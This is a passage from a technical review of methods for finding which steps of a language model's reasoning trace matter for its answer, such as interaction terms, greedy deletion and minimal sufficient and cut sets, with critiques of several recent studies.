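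They also tried replacing the trees with an ordinary regression that has a term for each interaction, and it was sometimes more accurate. This is encouraging for work on reasoning traces, which often have few enough steps to include every pair. A 22-step trace has 231 pairs, so the regression would need only 254 terms, counting the single steps and a constant. Interaction terms can help even researchers who want only Shapley values, since *PolySHAP* (2026) finds that including them in the regression makes Shapley value estimates more accurate.

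### Applications to reasoning steps

No published study appears to have used SPEX, ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP on the steps of a reasoning trace. A preliminary test in *ICE* (2026) keeps random subsets of steps, but it combines the results into overall rates of necessity and sufficiency, which cannot show which steps interact.

The closest work is *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). Its method, AttriCoT, treats the premises of a question and the steps of a trace as units. It removes one unit at a time, measures how the probabilities of every later step and of the answer change, and fits a formula that adds up a separate effect for each earlier unit. Because the model only has to score text it has already written, one run gives results for all the later steps.

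A second version also removes as many random pairs as there are units. To compare the two versions, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the units together, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the probability of later text fell. On grade-school mathematics, the extra runs improved the score by less than 1% for each of four open reasoning models. The formula has no terms for interactions, so this small gain doesn't show that they are rare. If two steps can substitute for each other, the formula can only spread their joint effect over the separate scores.

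The researchers could do a better analysis without running the models again. For every pair that AttriCoT removed, they already have the four runs that an interaction contrast requires: the full trace, the two single removals, and the pair removal. A trace with 50 units would give contrasts for 50 of its 1,225 pairs, or about 4%, all measured close to the complete input. Averaging the contrasts over many traces would show how common redundancy and conjunction are.

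Finding the interactions within a single trace would take more runs. At the largest budget that Butler and colleagues tested, ProxySPEX would need about 785 runs for a 22-step trace and 3,430 for a 70-step trace. At the earlier figure of 0.07 cents per run for short prompts, those runs would cost about $0.55 for the shorter trace and $2.40 for the longer one. SPEX with *b* = 8 would need 21,504 runs for the shorter trace, which would cost about $15.

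## Searching for the smallest sets of steps that suffice

Shapley values, variance shares and signed contrasts all measure how much units contribute to an answer. A researcher can also ask which sets of units are enough to produce it. In the parcel puzzle, the two minimal sufficient sets are the floor premises (*a* and *b*) and the bicycle premises (*c* and *d*). Together, these two sets determine the output for all 64 subsets.

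### Greedy deletion

Greedy deletion finds one sufficient set without checking every subset:

1. Run the model on the full trace and record the answer.
2. Delete one step and run the model again.
3. If the answer survives, leave the step out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat with the next step until every step has had its turn.

If extra steps never spoil an answer, one pass is enough, because any step the model needs in a longer trace is also needed in a shorter one. The search then takes *k* + 1 runs for *k* steps, the same number as a single-removal test, but its deletions accumulate from run to run.

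The table runs the search on the six premises in two orders.

| Delete | Premises left | Output | Delete | Premises left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | 1 | *f* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 1 |
| *b* | *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | 1 | *e* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 1 |
| *c* | *d*, *e*, *f* | 0, so restore *c* | *d* | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 |
| *d* | *c*, *e*, *f* | 0, so restore *d* | *c* | *a*, *b* | 1 |
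| *e* | *c*, *d*, *f* | 1 | *b* | *a* | 0, so restore *b* |
| *f* | *c*, *d* | 1 | *a* | *b* | 0, so restore *a* |

The search returns *c* and *d* if it starts from *a*, and *a* and *b* if it starts from *f*. No order returns all four, because once the search removes a premise from one route, it must keep the other route intact. A researcher who ran the search only once might conclude that the discarded route was useless.

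The order of deletion can also change the size of the result. Suppose the input included a confession that was enough by itself. A search that tried deleting the confession first would remove it and end with two premises, but a search that tried deleting it last would end with the confession alone.

The search may stop too early if extra steps can spoil an answer. In the coin puzzle, greedy deletion keeps both premises because removing either one alone changes the answer, even though removing both leaves it the same.

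### Sufficient sets and cut sets

A cut set is a set of premises whose removal changes the answer. It must include at least one member of every sufficient set, because any sufficient set it missed would still yield the answer. In mathematics, a set that shares a member with every set on a list is called a hitting set of that list. If adding premises to a sufficient set never changes the answer, the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. Here, the minimal sufficient sets *ab* and *cd* give the minimal cut sets *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. The rule also works in reverse, and the minimal hitting sets of those four cut sets are *ab* and *cd*.

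The idea comes from fault diagnosis. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) considers a machine that does not behave as its design predicts. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the machine did. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behavior. The diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one component from every conflict. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) extends this relationship to machine learning, linking the sets of inputs that explain a prediction to the sets that explain why the model did not predict something else.

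A researcher can use this duality to find the routes that a greedy search discards. Suppose the first search returned *c* and *d*. The researcher deletes *c* from the full input, finds that the model still names Dana, and searches the remaining five premises, which gives *a* and *b*. Any further sufficient set would remain intact after the removal of at least one of the pairs *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. Removing any one of these pairs changes the answer, so the list is complete. This takes 17 runs instead of 64: one for the full input, six for the first search, one to delete *c*, five for the second search and four for the pairs.

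Such a list can easily miss sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version.

Longer traces can have too many sets to list. Suppose a calculation has ten intermediate results, the trace states each one twice, and the model needs one copy of each. The 20 steps then have only ten minimal cut sets, one for each pair of copies, but 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. If the steps instead form ten separate two-step routes, any one of which is enough, there are ten minimal sufficient sets and 1,024 minimal cut sets. If any ten of the 20 steps are enough, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets.

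Proving that both lists are complete takes at least one run per set, because what the model does for each set can't be inferred from any other run. The ten repeated results therefore require at least 1,034 runs. A researcher who suspected repetition could instead delete both copies of one result at a time, which would find all the cut sets in ten runs.

### Core steps in long mathematical traces

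Nikankin and colleagues used greedy deletion on traces from five reasoning models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. The problems came from two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and MATH-500. As before, they counted a set of steps as sufficient if at least four out of five completions were correct.

A single sentence such as "So the answer is −21" would pass that test. The researchers therefore deleted every step that stated the answer or was sufficient by itself, and dropped traces that no longer worked. They also required the remaining steps to be "attainable", meaning that the model could plausibly have written them. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability:

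attainability = 1 − (*P*<sub>subset</sub> − *P*<sub>full trace</sub>) / (*P*<sub>answer alone</sub> − *P*<sub>full trace</sub>).

If the perplexity is 2 for the full trace, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the chosen steps, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

They compared three orders for deleting steps. The first used the model's internals to rank steps by how strongly they influenced the probabilities of later steps. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and ranked the steps by importance. The third was random. The table gives the final set's size as a share of the steps searched, across the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

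| Order of deletion | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 18.0–30.8% | 25.3% |
| Random | 21.8–33.4% | 27.7% |
| Gemini's ranking | 31.4–42.5% | 37.5% |

According to the paper, the internal ranking consistently finds the smallest sets, but its advantage over a random order is only 2.4 points on average. For Olmo 3 on HARP, the random order found smaller sets, at 24.1% compared with 26.3% for the internal ranking.

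Gemini's larger sets are a poor result, but they are still minimal in the sense that the greedy search could delete nothing more from them. They are larger because the search deleted steps in a different order. Gemini may have protected the steps of a full derivation when a few steps that summarized it would have been enough. For Olmo 3 on MATH-500, changing only the deletion order changed the core size from 18% to 34%, so a published core size depends on the search as well as the trace.

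Some evidence suggests that the choice of steps is not arbitrary. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the search would keep or discard a step. Even when the search went through steps in random order, the classifier was right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some steps therefore tend to survive in many orders, perhaps because they have no substitute.

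Randomness in the model's answers probably makes the search return sets that are too small. A set that gives the right answer only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least four correct completions out of five. The search also retries failed deletions, which gives a harmful deletion several chances to pass. Retesting each final set with new completions would correct for this.

#### What the filters removed

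Before searching, Nikankin and colleagues cut each trace to its shortest sufficient opening, which averaged between 34% and 64% of the trace. They did this partly to leave one coherent path to the answer instead of several redundant ones. This suits a study of which steps matter within a path, but it discards some of the redundancy an auditor would want to find. If a model writes premises *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in that order, the cut falls after *b* and removes the bicycle route.

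Cutting the reasoning to its shortest sufficient opening also means that no two sufficient sets within it can be completely separate, provided that extra steps never spoil the answer. The opening doesn't suffice without its last step, so every sufficient set within it must include that step.

The earlier filter also removed steps jointly, deleting all the answer-giving steps from correct traces for problems that the models could not reliably solve without reasoning. This made between 29% and 67% of the traces insufficient, depending on the model and benchmark. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted a single step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts, and these changes rarely had a meaningful effect. Models often state an answer several times, so the filter's large effect fits the researchers' explanation that the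 traces are redundant. However, the two experiments may not have used the same traces, and a trace that states its answer only once could fail the filter without any redundancy.

### Minimal cores in shorter traces

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) searched for sufficient sets of steps in traces from four models, including GPT-5, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. They asked the models for numbered steps and got about ten per trace. Before each deletion, their search tests every remaining step, then removes the one whose loss does the least harm. For a trace of *k* steps, this takes up to *k*(*k* + 1)/2 tests, or 55 for ten steps and 2,485 for 70.

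On average, the search removed 46% of the steps, and the remaining steps gave the model's original answer in 86% of cases. It kept an average of 3.8 of GPT-5's 9.8 steps on grade-school mathematics, and 6.7 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 10.2 steps on harder competition problems. The 86% is puzzling because the search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, which should give 100%. Perhaps the answers vary between runs and some deletions passed by chance.

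A comparison at fixed lengths bears more directly on interactions. The researchers removed the same share of steps in three ways and measured how often the model still gave its original answer, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | 40% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 57% | 47% |
| Lowest single-removal scores | 77% | 70% |
| Greedy deletion | 84% | 79% |

Each single-removal score measures the effect of removing one step from the full trace. If two steps state the same result, both can score near zero, and both can then be removed. Greedy deletion tests the second copy after removing the first. This could explain its lead of seven to nine points, but greedy deletion also checks the answer after every removal, which would help even without interactions.

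Chowdhury and Manocha also report that three steps account for 65% of the total harm from removing steps one at a time. They acknowledge that the resulting scores can miss steps that substitute for one another. The 65% may therefore describe only the steps that lack a full substitute.

One published example asks for *a*² + *b*², given that *a* + *b* = 10 and *ab* = 21. The trace first expands (*a* + *b*)² and gets 58. It then solves for the two numbers, 3 and 7, and checks that 9 + 49 = 58. The published core has three of the six steps, evidently the first derivation. But the last step of that derivation already gives the answer, which a model could copy. A search that kept removing steps until no more could be removed should probably have ended with one step. The core looks more like a minimal proof for a reader than the smallest set of steps from which the model can answer.

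### Pruning with regenerated steps

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prune traces in one pass from beginning to end. They start with a trace that leads to the correct answer. For each step, they keep the text before it, replace the step, and have a model write the rest several times. Another model judges each new version. The step's score is one minus the average judgment, so if 30% of the new versions succeed, the score is 0.7. They keep the step if its score exceeds a threshold.

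The table gives the average number of steps before and after pruning. Qwen2.5 wrote the replacements for both its own traces and the QwQ traces.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 8.1 → 2.0 | 23.9 → 3.0 |
| Commonsense questions | 3.7 → 3.0 | 17.8 → 7.4 |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 50.3 → 11.0 |
| AIME (advanced competition) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 108.7 → 76.7 |

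Accuracy also rose, from 90% to 97% for Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems. The procedure uses the correct answer to choose which traces to prune, so this gain doesn't show that the model would do better without access to the answer.

The replacement and everything after it must differ in meaning from the original, so the test removes a step together with all the later ones and checks whether the model can finish another way. The number of steps kept therefore partly measures how hard the problem is for the model. On an easy problem the model can usually finish another way, so nearly every step looks unnecessary, while on an AIME problem it usually can't, so nearly every step is kept.

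This rule also keeps some irrelevant steps. Suppose a trace mentions the office elevators, then the two floor premises, then the two bicycle premises. Testing the elevator step removes all five steps, and the model fails, so the elevator step stays. The floor premises stay for the same reason. The bicycle premises are removed because the model can already answer from the floor premises. If Yu and colleagues enforce the difference in meaning strictly, their method tends to return every step up to the point where the model can answer.

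### Critical steps and jointly sufficient steps

These results measure something different from the low single-removal figures, such as the 0% to 8.9% of critical steps in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, so the difference between them is not the amount of redundancy.

| Study | Where one step ends | Traces included | Share kept as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | Paragraph or reasoning phrase | Correct | 8–39% of the trace, always its opening |
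| Nikankin and colleagues | Sentence or paragraph | Correct, and the model needs the trace | 18–31% of a sufficient opening |
| Chowdhury and Manocha | Usually a numbered step | Correct or not | 39–66% of the trace |
| Yu and colleagues | Blank line | Correct | 13–98% of the trace |

Segmentation alone can change the result considerably. The search kept 67% of paragraphs when Chowdhury and Manocha divided traces by paragraph, but only 49% of sentences when they divided them by sentence.

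The denominator matters as much, because Nikankin and colleagues' 18% to 31% is a share of the opening they searched. Multiplying by the average share of the trace that the opening covers gives roughly 7% to 19% of the full trace. Their choice of problems matters too, because they excluded those that the model could usually solve without reasoning. The smallest sufficient set for such problems is empty, but *How Much Thinking is Enough?* always keeps at least one step.

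A fair comparison uses the same trace, division into steps and prompt for both measurements. If adding steps never makes a sufficient set insufficient, a greedy search must keep every individually critical step, and any other step it keeps has a substitute elsewhere in the trace. In the parcel puzzle, no premise is critical but the search keeps two premises, so another route to the answer exists. If the search keeps only the critical steps, they are the only minimal sufficient set.

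Chowdhury and Manocha already have the data for this comparison, because the first round of their search deletes each step individually from the full trace. For a new 22-step trace, a single-removal test takes 23 runs, and a one-pass search adds at most 21, since its first deletion repeats one of those runs. At the earlier rate of 0.07 cents per run, all 44 runs cost about three cents, or about 15 cents with five completions per run.
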